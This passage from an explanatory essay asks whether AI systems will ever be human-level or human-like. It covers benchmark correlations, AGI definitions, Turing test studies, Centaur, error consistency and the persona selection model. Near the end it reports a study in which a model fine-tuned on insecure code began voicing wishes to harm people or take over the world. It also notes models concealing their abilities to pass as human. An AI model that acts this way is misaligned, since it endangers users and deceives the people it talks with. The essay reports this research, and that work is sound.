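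In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same method to language models, with the models as test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests. All 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. A single weighted sum of scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, accounted for 90% of the variation between 19 models. Krakauer also cites a larger study of 591 models, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which the figure was 66%.

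Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Models from 2023 are worse at nearly everything than models from 2025, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate across models from both years, even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the average correlation among the five benchmarks was 0.71, and the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives the same warning about its own data, which showed a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so even quite different tests mostly rank the models alike.

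Krakauer converts these results into an effective number of dimensions:

$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_K)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_K^2}$$

Each *λ* is the amount of variation that one component accounts for, and *K* is the number of benchmarks. *d* ranges from 1, when a single component accounts for all the variation, to *K*, when all the components account for equal amounts. For the five benchmarks, *d* is about 1.2, or 1.6 without the trend over time.

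Treating the ten abilities as 1.6 independent ones greatly overstates the chance of landing in the box. It gives 0.2^1.6, or about 8%, whereas the table above gives between one in 6,600 and one in 1,500 for correlations of 0.7 to 0.8. The formula for *d* gives little weight to small differences between abilities, but these are enough to push a system out of a narrow box.

Correlations also don't show where the human range lies for each ability. Suppose a series of models improves at arithmetic and drawing in perfect step, but their arithmetic is already superhuman when their drawing is still worse than a small child's. The correlation is 1, yet there may be no model in the series that is within the human range at both. The 20% in the bottom row of the table requires both perfect correlation and that AI enters and leaves the human range at the same point for every ability. Benchmark correlations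 alone can't establish the second condition, so they tend to make the box look like an easier target than it is.

### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to build its Capabilities Index, which it describes as a single scale of general capability. The index places models and benchmarks on the same scale, and a model's value predicts its score on each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares this to giving Elo ratings to chess puzzles as well as players. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5, the best model of June 2026, at about 162. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* finds the same limitation in other measures of AI.

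Researchers disagree about what such a scale measures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

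If the link between abilities is deep, the abilities of future models will keep rising together. If it is contingent, they will do so only while companies keep spending money on all of them, and a company that concentrates on a few can produce a very uneven profile.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. The main component accounted for about half of the variation in this larger set of benchmarks. A second, much weaker component, which was only borderline significant, separated models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised it as a measure of how much a model resembles Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on software agents.

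Other studies have found different numbers of components. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 analysis found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) where Ilić found one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too little of what intelligence involves. Written exams can't show whether a model can learn from last week's conversation, however many are included.

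### The spider chart

Grace illustrated her argument about uneven progress with a spider chart, in which each ability is a spoke running out from the centre. If human level is a ring around the centre and AI advances along the spokes at different speeds, AI will be far outside the ring on most spokes by the time it reaches the ring on the slowest one.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that AI reaches the bottom of the human range in ten abilities at ten independent random times, spread evenly over 20 years. These times divide the 20 years into eleven gaps that are equal on average, so the last ability is expected to arrive after

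$$\frac{10}{11} \times 20 \approx 18.2 \text{ years}$$

The abilities reach human level after ten years on average. When the last one does, the ten have therefore been at or above human level for an average of 8.2 years, or 9.1 years excluding the last one.

Is there ever a moment when all ten are within the human range? That depends on how long AI takes to cross the range in each ability. If every crossing takes *w* years, the slowest ability must arrive less than *w* years after the fastest, or the fastest will already have left. With *x* = *w*/20, the chance of this is

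$$P = 10x^9 - 9x^{10}$$

The chance that AI is ever in the box is about one in 34,000 if each crossing takes five years, 1% if each takes ten, and 24% if each takes fifteen. Slow progress within each ability therefore doesn't guarantee that AI will ever be in the box. The crossings have to be long compared with the time between AI reaching the first human range and reaching the last. If AI reached all ten ranges within four years and took ten years to cross each one, it would certainly spend some time in the box.

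For example, the best programs in chess and mathematics were never within the human range at the same time. Chess programs had surpassed the best human players by about 2006, roughly sixteen years before OpenAI's program proved its first adapted Olympiad problems.

They were separate programs, however, and Grace's argument works only if one system has all the abilities. A language model might play chess like an amateur because nobody trained it for chess, even though better programs exist. But if it can run other software, it can use a chess engine or a calculator, and its profile then includes their superhuman abilities.

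Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, used Grace's chart to criticise milestones based on jobs. His example is a machine that can do 95% of occupations at least as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He expected a machine that had just reached human level in the last of these occupations to be vastly superhuman in many or most of the others. He therefore thought AI would seem to move quickly past the milestone, unless the abilities it needs to improve itself come last.

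A system can also have large effects before it reaches the at-least-human region. One that is superhuman at AI research but very bad at folding laundry is outside both regions, yet this weakness wouldn't slow its research. AI Impacts therefore warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets the definition.

### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to draw such a profile for real systems. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can "match or exceed" the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists have built from a century of data on human mental tests, and gives each a maximum of ten points.

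| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero for long-term storage comes from tasks such as recalling a conversation from the day before, which most people find easy. Both models lost marks on retrieval because they often made up facts, although they were quick to produce ideas and words. In mathematics, GPT-5 answered questions that many educated adults could not answer.

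Since no ability can earn more than ten points, the score measures how close a system is to the at-least-human region. A system in the box gets the same score as one far above it. GPT-5 was outside both regions because it had no appreciable long-term storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They also acknowledge that other weightings of the ten abilities would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems in the study do not meet the definition at all, because it requires parity across the whole profile. Adding the ten scores lets a high score in mathematics compensate for a low one in memory, while multiplying them would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

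"A Definition of AGI" also argues that "capability contortions" hide weaknesses in AI systems. For instance, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of its earlier work each time it starts. According to the paper, this takes a lot of computation and is unlikely to be enough for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who cares only about whether the work gets done may object that people also compensate for poor memories, with diaries and filing cabinets. The same system can therefore score differently on a profile of mental abilities and a profile of tasks.

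These scores are for systems now well behind the best. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. At least one of the gaps has narrowed since. Hendrycks and colleagues had counted the ARC-AGI tests, a series of abstract puzzles, as part of reasoning about new problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on the version called ARC-AGI-3. That result is little evidence about long-term memory, which a model may still lack even if it reasons well.

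### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel predict that AI will become broadly capable "without passing through a phase of being overall humanlike", because its architecture differs from a brain's and it did not evolve. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the degree that it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we are not used to.

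They go further and deny that a system has an overall level of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. There are countless goals and environments, and nobody can list and weigh them without making arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give it a very different score. In their view, intelligence has no well-defined summit, and no three-quarter mark that every system must pass, as a climber must on any path up a mountain.

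Because intelligence comprises many abilities, a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle is not necessarily far below us in other respects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people without casting doubt on their general intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high score on an IQ test, even if the same score would be informative about a person.

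The benchmark studies fit only part of this account. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly enough that one number summarises a good deal about a language model, more than one would expect if its strengths were unrelated. But the studies compare language models with one another, and a scale that ranks them well may still be a poor way to compare any of them with a person.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He pointed out that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He also noted that nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He wrote that human intelligence would be "stuck in the corner somewhere" on a map of all possible kinds, and concluded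 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the absence of a single scale. If a machine is at least as good as a person at every listed ability and better at some, it comes out ahead however we weight them. The weighting matters only for mixed profiles, which are better than a person's in some abilities and worse in others, such as those of the squirrel and today's AI. So once someone has chosen the abilities, the at-least-human region is well defined without an overall measure of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call a list of human abilities anthropocentric, but it is reasonable for finding out whether a machine can do what people do.

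Kelly's better argument against anyone reaching that region is that engineers always face trade-offs. A machine that does everything can't match specialised machines, and after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher, made a related point in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, published in Communications of the ACM. His examples were Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and AlphaGo, each of which was superb at one thing and could do nothing else.

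Language models have since become good at many things at once, and their scores on different benchmarks rise together. Krakauer found that the models that are best at mathematics also tend to be better at programming, the opposite of what we would expect if trade-offs dominated. When he removed the main component, most of the correlations turned negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic accounts for this apparent trade-off. The main component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores adds up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark forces lower ones elsewhere. With five benchmarks, that alone produces an average of about −0.25. Trade-offs may still exist at a fixed budget, but so far developers have been able to raise the whole profile by spending more.

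### General intelligence without a complete profile

Other philosophers and scientists think AI has already reached the target. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that, by reasonable standards, current AI systems are generally intelligent. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases, such as people, and clear failures, such as pocket calculators. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument at length.

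Their main argument is that it would be unfair to require a complete profile of abilities from a machine, because many people would fail that standard. We credit other people with general intelligence based on their conversation and problem-solving, without requiring each of them to be good at everything, and language models have provided stronger evidence than we usually ask of a person.

The word "almost" makes this a much larger target than the at-least-human region. In the example with ten independent abilities, each with a 90% chance of being at least human, there is a 35% chance that all ten are and a 93% chance that at least eight are. So GPT-5 could fail the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues because of its memory while Chen and his co-authors count similar systems as generally intelligent, even if the two groups agree about what each system can do.

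They do disagree about which abilities belong on the list. Chen and his co-authors leave out bodily skills, because people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also leave out the ability to form one's own goals. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that they had defined general intelligence by what people can do and then dismissed the demand for motor skills as a bias towards people. He wrote that the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent by their original definition. Will Conner thought that general intelligence plausibly requires setting new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that the commentary contained no real argument against this.

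The result also depends on which people AI is compared with. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that employers look for people who specialise in the job rather than hiring at random. A Google DeepMind framework measures AI against skilled adults. It counts a system as "competent" AGI if it outperforms half of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and as "expert" AGI if it outperforms 90%. Its 2025 update put AI one level below competent, at "emerging". A system can thus be at least as good as a random adult at nearly everything and still fall short of the typical professional in most professions.

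## What counts as human-like behaviour

Two systems with the same ability profile may behave differently. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, treats human-level intelligence as a matter of degree and human-like intelligence as a matter of form. He assumes that human-like minds occupy a compact region around human intelligence and are similar enough for a single model to describe them all at a suitable level of abstraction. How much of the space this region fills depends on the level chosen, because a very abstract model would also fit many strange machines, while a very detailed one might fit only humans.

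### Tolerance

We can make this choice explicit by putting a tolerance into the definition. A system is human-like to tolerance *e* if its responses differ from people's by no more than *e* on average across a given set of situations.

A convenient measure of the difference between a system's behaviour and people's is the share of the system's responses that would have to change for the two to match. If people choose tea over coffee 70% of the time and a system chooses tea 90% of the time, the difference is 0.2. The measure runs from 0, for identical behaviour, to 1, for no overlap.

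People also differ from one another, which puts a natural minimum on *e*. Suppose that seven people in ten always choose tea and the other three always choose coffee. Two people picked at random then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If we set *e* below 0.42, two people would on average differ too much to count as behaving alike, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard than people meet. The minimum is much lower for questions that nearly everybody answers the same way, such as the sum of two and two.

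This minimum applies when we compare a system with individuals. A system that chooses at random, with a 70% chance of tea, matches the population exactly, though nobody in the example behaves that way. A system can also be closer to the population than the average person is. One that always chooses tea differs from the population by 0.3, while individuals differ from the population by 0.42 on average.

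The size of the target depends on the tolerance and how many situations the test includes. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, and a system passes if its answers differ from a typical person's on no more than a certain share of them. The table shows what fraction of all possible answer sheets would pass.

| Share of answers that may differ | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
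| 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 65 quadrillion |
| 25% | 2% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 40% | 25% | 3% |

The phrase "answers like a person" can thus describe a quarter of the space or almost none of it. Adding questions shrinks the target only if they test something new. A system that agrees with people about tea in general, for example, will probably also agree with them about tea on a particular day. These fractions measure only the target's size, and turning them into probabilities requires a weighting over the space.

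### The Turing test

The best-known test of human-likeness, the Turing test, is coarse. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 online participants. Each judge held both conversations side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

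The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. The plain prompt told a model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and added some background information. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

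| Machine | Judged human after 5 minutes | Judged human after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 21% | not tested |

Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the machine as the human half of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt more often than that, so they usually mistook the machine and the person for each other. Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine may fit that idea of a person better than a real person. They add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

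The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model. The same parameters can therefore produce behaviour inside or outside the target, depending on a few paragraphs of instructions. The result also depended on the judges. LLaMa with a persona fooled the online participants 65% of the time but the students only 45%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have benefited from common ground with their fellow students, such as the latest slang and campus lunch spots.

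Few judges tested intelligence the way Turing had imagined. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's not knowing something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it to be human, so a language model has to hide part of what it can do in order to pass.

Machines did somewhat less well in other experiments of this kind. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger and guessed whether it was a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the stranger was a bot. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared group discussions between people with discussions written by language models, and picked out the human ones 61% of the time. None of these experiments shows how a machine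 would behave over a month of working with someone, which would involve far more situations.

### Predicting people's choices

Psychology experiments allow a finer comparison, because they record each choice a person makes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to predict such choices. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 experiments, which contain more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts they have to discover. Other experiments concern memory, categories or planning.

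The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants and had Centaur predict each of their choices from the earlier ones. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists use for particular experiments 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

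Centaur also predicted choices in experiments unlike those in its training data. That data included no experiments with exactly three slot machines, yet Centaur scored 0.42 on one, compared with 0.98 for a specialised model (lower is better). In a set of economic games, it predicted people's decisions 64% of the time and an artificial player's only 35% of the time. Human participants had shown a similar pattern.

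Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%. Halfway through the experiment, the payout rates swap. If a player chooses the first machine for 53 turns and then the second for the rest, the rule "same as last time" predicts every choice after the first except the switch. But a simulated player who followed that rule would never switch.

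When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, using its own earlier choices instead of a person's, it often adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama without the extra training came closer to the expected pattern, though it was worse at prediction. But the expected pattern came from a standard learning model, so this part of the study didn't compare Centaur directly with people.

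The two groups disagree about another slot-machine task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues reported that, playing by itself, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining turns did not affect Centaur the way it affects people. Similar earnings can't settle the disagreement, because players can explore at different times and still earn the same amount. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people.

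The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur further and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack was more impressed, and told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model to do all these types of task "just like a human subject".

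Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains how people think, which a purely behavioural target does not require. But one objection also applies to behaviour. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur only reads a story about someone taking part in an experiment and predicts how it continues, and never takes part itself. Its success can therefore cover only the patterns of behaviour that remain once the experiment is written down as text. A person's hesitation before pressing a button, for example, may not be recorded.

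### Making the same mistakes

If two students both get 90% in an exam, a teacher who suspects copying will check whether they got the same questions wrong. Researchers compare people and machines in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with a score called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the images by chance. *κ* is 0 if they agree on 90.5%, about 0.79 if they agree on 98%, and 1 only if they make their errors on exactly the same images.

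Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks on photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But agreement beyond chance (*κ*) between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and the mixed pictures. Networks that recognised ordinary photographs more accurately did not make more human-like errors.

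Newer systems have come closer. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, had the most human-like errors of any model tested until then, although nobody had trained it to classify images. It still agreed with people substantially less than people agreed with each other. On another set of distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025) found values of *κ* between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models.

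Part of the gap can come from a difference in ability. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that *κ* can't be high if one observer is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a person gets 90% of the images right and a machine 60%. Even if the machine misses every image the person misses, they agree on only 70% of the images, compared with 58% expected by chance, so *κ* is at most 0.29. If the machine never makes a mistake, *κ* is 0 whichever images the person misses. A machine with superhuman accuracy fails this test of behaviour because of its capability.

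Klein and colleagues also reanalysed earlier results and found that many of the differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable, but the general difference between people and machines remained. They explain that when the person and the machine are equally accurate, a *κ* of 0.3 is what one would see if the machine copied 30% of the person's responses and gave the rest independently.

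In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted images by how much harder people found them than undistorted ones, and compared models with people at each level. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design, when the distortion was mild, but less human-like errors when it was severe. Models trained on both pictures and text did well at both levels. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. When the distortion was so severe that people could only guess, they hardly agreed even with one another, so the comparison was no longer informative.

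So changing the images can reverse which of two machines is more human-like, even if the tolerance and the way of measuring errors stay the same.

Recent studies of language models also give different answers at different levels of detail. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted errors on reasoning tasks into categories and found that models and people made similar kinds of error in similar proportions. The order of the material influenced the models less than people, and less consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people and models had difficulty with different types of question. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models were among the least accurate on counting objects, one of the easiest types for people. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and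 model accuracy was −0.64. However, the people and the models answered different sets of questions. The questions were also written to make models fail, so the correlation describes material that is unusually difficult for machines.

### Playing like a person

Behaviour and capability are especially easy to separate in board games, because a rating measures a player's strength and the game record shows which moves the player chose. Limiting how far ahead an ordinary chess engine looks can bring it down to a beginner's level, but it then blunders like the chess programs of the 1980s, not like a beginner.

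*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program designed to play the move a person would play. Its designers trained nine versions on games from the website Lichess, each on players within a narrow band of ratings between about 1100 and 1900. Maia, which uses no lookahead, predicted between 46% and 52% of people's moves, and each version did best on players near the level it had trained on. The designers compared it with Stockfish, a conventional engine, at several search depths, and with earlier and weaker versions of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The best of these predicted about 46% of moves, roughly the same as Maia's lowest result.

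Some of a human-like program's 48% error rate is unavoidable, because players at the same level choose different moves in the same position. If seven in ten players at a given level would take a pawn and three would castle, the best possible prediction is right 70% of the time. Nobody knows exactly what the maximum accuracy is for chess as a whole, since most positions after the opening occur only once.

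Later programs predicted moves more accurately or covered a wider range of players. *Maia-2* (2024) uses a single model for all levels and tests whether its predictions stay coherent as the player's rating changes. Separate models for each level might predict that players rated 1300 find a good move, players rated 1400 miss it and players rated 1500 find it. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) adds an explicit description of how people think about a position and reports a 25% improvement over Maia.

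Silver and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Go for their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero. They trained one network on human games and another of the same design through self-play alone. The network trained on human games predicted about 54% of professional players' moves, and the self-taught one about 49%. But the self-taught program played much better and defeated the other within its first 24 hours of training.

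Training on human games thus made the network more human-like and weaker. But the difference in likeness was surprisingly small. The self-taught network had never seen a human game and still picked the professional's move about half the time, presumably because professionals often find a move that any strong player would choose. This agreement comes from capability and is weak evidence of a human style. Detecting a human style would require positions in which several moves are equally good, or in which people usually go wrong.

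### Whether stronger models become less human-like

Researchers have studied this question most closely through reading. People slow down at words they do not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave the word in advance. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. If a model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisal should help predict how long the reader spends on each word.

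*Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) reports that studies from 2018 and 2020 found that surprisal predicted reading times more accurately as models became better at predicting text. Later studies with larger models found the opposite. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), Oh and Schuler tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two collections of reading times. Within each family, the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal fit human reading times.

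Names account for part of the decline. A large model is trained on so much text that it can often predict which person or place a sentence is about to mention, so the reading time estimated from its predictions is too short for readers who lack this knowledge. Oh and Schuler attribute the decline to larger models' tendency to memorise sequences of words.

Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, explains how both sets of studies could be right. He varied the size of the models and the amount of training text, and found that most models of contemporary size fitted human reading best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With more text, their predictions moved away from human expectations. Models that were too small never reached a good fit. Centaur is based on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens,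 thousands of times the amount that gave the best fit.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) confirms that surprisal explains less about reading as models become larger and more powerful. The best predictions come from models that behave like n-gram models, which guess the next word from only the last few. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) examines sentences that readers initially misread, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Researchers measure how much surprisal slows people down in ordinary sentences and use the result to predict the delay at a word like "fell". The actual delay is far longer than predicted.

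This evidence is good, but it covers one kind of behaviour. On other tests, stronger systems have come closer to people. Binz and colleagues built Centaur on a model with 70 billion parameters, and their smaller version, built on one with 8 billion, predicted people's choices in unfamiliar experiments less reliably. Before Imagen, the image model with the most human-like errors was an unusually large network with 22 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 fooled more judges than GPT-4o did when both had the plain prompt.

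The difference seems to depend on whether people's limitations matter to the test. A model that predicts text better than any reader will be a poor substitute for a reader, because its extra knowledge affects every prediction. In a conversation, it can leave that knowledge out of its replies. A stronger model may therefore be better at imitating a person when asked to, while processing sentences less like a person does.

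### One set of conversations, several judges

Jones and Bergen published the transcripts of their Turing tests, so other researchers could test the same behaviour more closely. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of these conversations, each containing one with a person and one with a machine. The human judges had been right about these pairs 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right 78% of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right 89% of the time.

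The persona prompt reduced the human judges' accuracy from 69% to 40% and Claude's from 96% to 59%, but it made little difference to GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in word choice. A model playing a slangy teenager with a believable life story may still choose words with the regularity typical of language models.

There is a simple relation between a judge's success and the tolerance. Suppose that a judge sees one conversation at a time, that half of the conversations are with machines, and that the judge is right a share *a* of the time. The difference between the machines' and the people's conversations must then be at least

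$$e \geq 2a - 1$$

When GPTZero judged the conversations one by one, it was right 77% of the time, so *e* averages at least 0.55 for the machines in the experiment. If a judge is right only half the time, the formula gives a minimum of 0, so *e* could have any value, because the judge may have missed a real difference. Passing a Turing test therefore can't show that a machine is human-like to any tolerance stricter than its judges could detect.

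Hager and colleagues caution that the best judges were newer than the machines they judged, and may have learned to recognise those machines from examples of their output. GPTZero was also right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, whose simple rules produce text unlike a language model's. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA correctly every time.

GPTZero thus rates a 1960s chatbot as more human-like than GPT-4.5 with a persona, while the human judges rated GPT-4.5 as more human-like. What counts as human-like depends on the test, so until someone specifies one, the human-like region has no definite members or size and cannot be called small.

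## How training on human data changes the odds

AI developers first train language models to predict text that people wrote. This can make a small region of the space of possible systems very likely, much as training on photographs makes a program generate faces. In the formula *P* = *f* × *r*, *f* is the target's share of the space, and *r* is how many times more likely the target is than if developers picked evenly from the space. Training on human text is the main reason to expect a large *r*. The size of *r* depends on what models learn from that text and how much of that learning survives later training.

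### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most developed account of why language models behave like people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the underlying idea to earlier writers.

Marks and colleagues start their account with pretraining. To predict how a speech by Barack Obama continues, a model needs some representation of what Obama believes and how he talks. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. A pretrained model therefore resembles an author who can write many characters. These characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas, include real people, fictional people and robots from science fiction.

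A pretrained model can already serve as a rough assistant. Developers give it the transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful "Assistant", and the model predicts what the Assistant says next. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The transcript makes a helpful answer the most likely continuation.

Developers then use post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, to adjust the model's parameters so that the Assistant's answers become more helpful and accurate. According to the persona selection model, this stage selects one of the many characters the model can already write, rather than creating a new mind, and refines that character's personality, beliefs and goals. These traits then largely determine how the product behaves. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes this as a shift in weight that makes the Assistant much more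 likely to appear, though the other characters remain available.

If this is right, the relevant space is the characters in human writing, most of whom think and talk more or less like people, rather than all possible minds. Some of these characters also carry more weight than others. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) studies models that play a character, such as a pirate or a dragon, and judge whether a text is their own. When a model plays the pirate, for example, its verdict depends on how surprising the text is to the pirate compared with how surprising it is to the Assistant, even when a third character wrote the text. The Assistant remains the model's point of reference while it plays someone else.

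### Insecure code and old bird names

The persona selection model predicts that training on one kind of answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, and that this will affect its other answers too.

Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. Its answers on unrelated topics then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues explain both results by arguing that a person who answers requests with insecure code is more likely to express a desire to harm people, and that a person who uses archaic bird names is more likely to answer other questions as someone in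 the nineteenth century would.

One can treat this kind of training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a competent programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose these characters put a security hole in 0.5%, 25% and 50% of their answers, respectively. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities as the model is trained on more answers with security holes.

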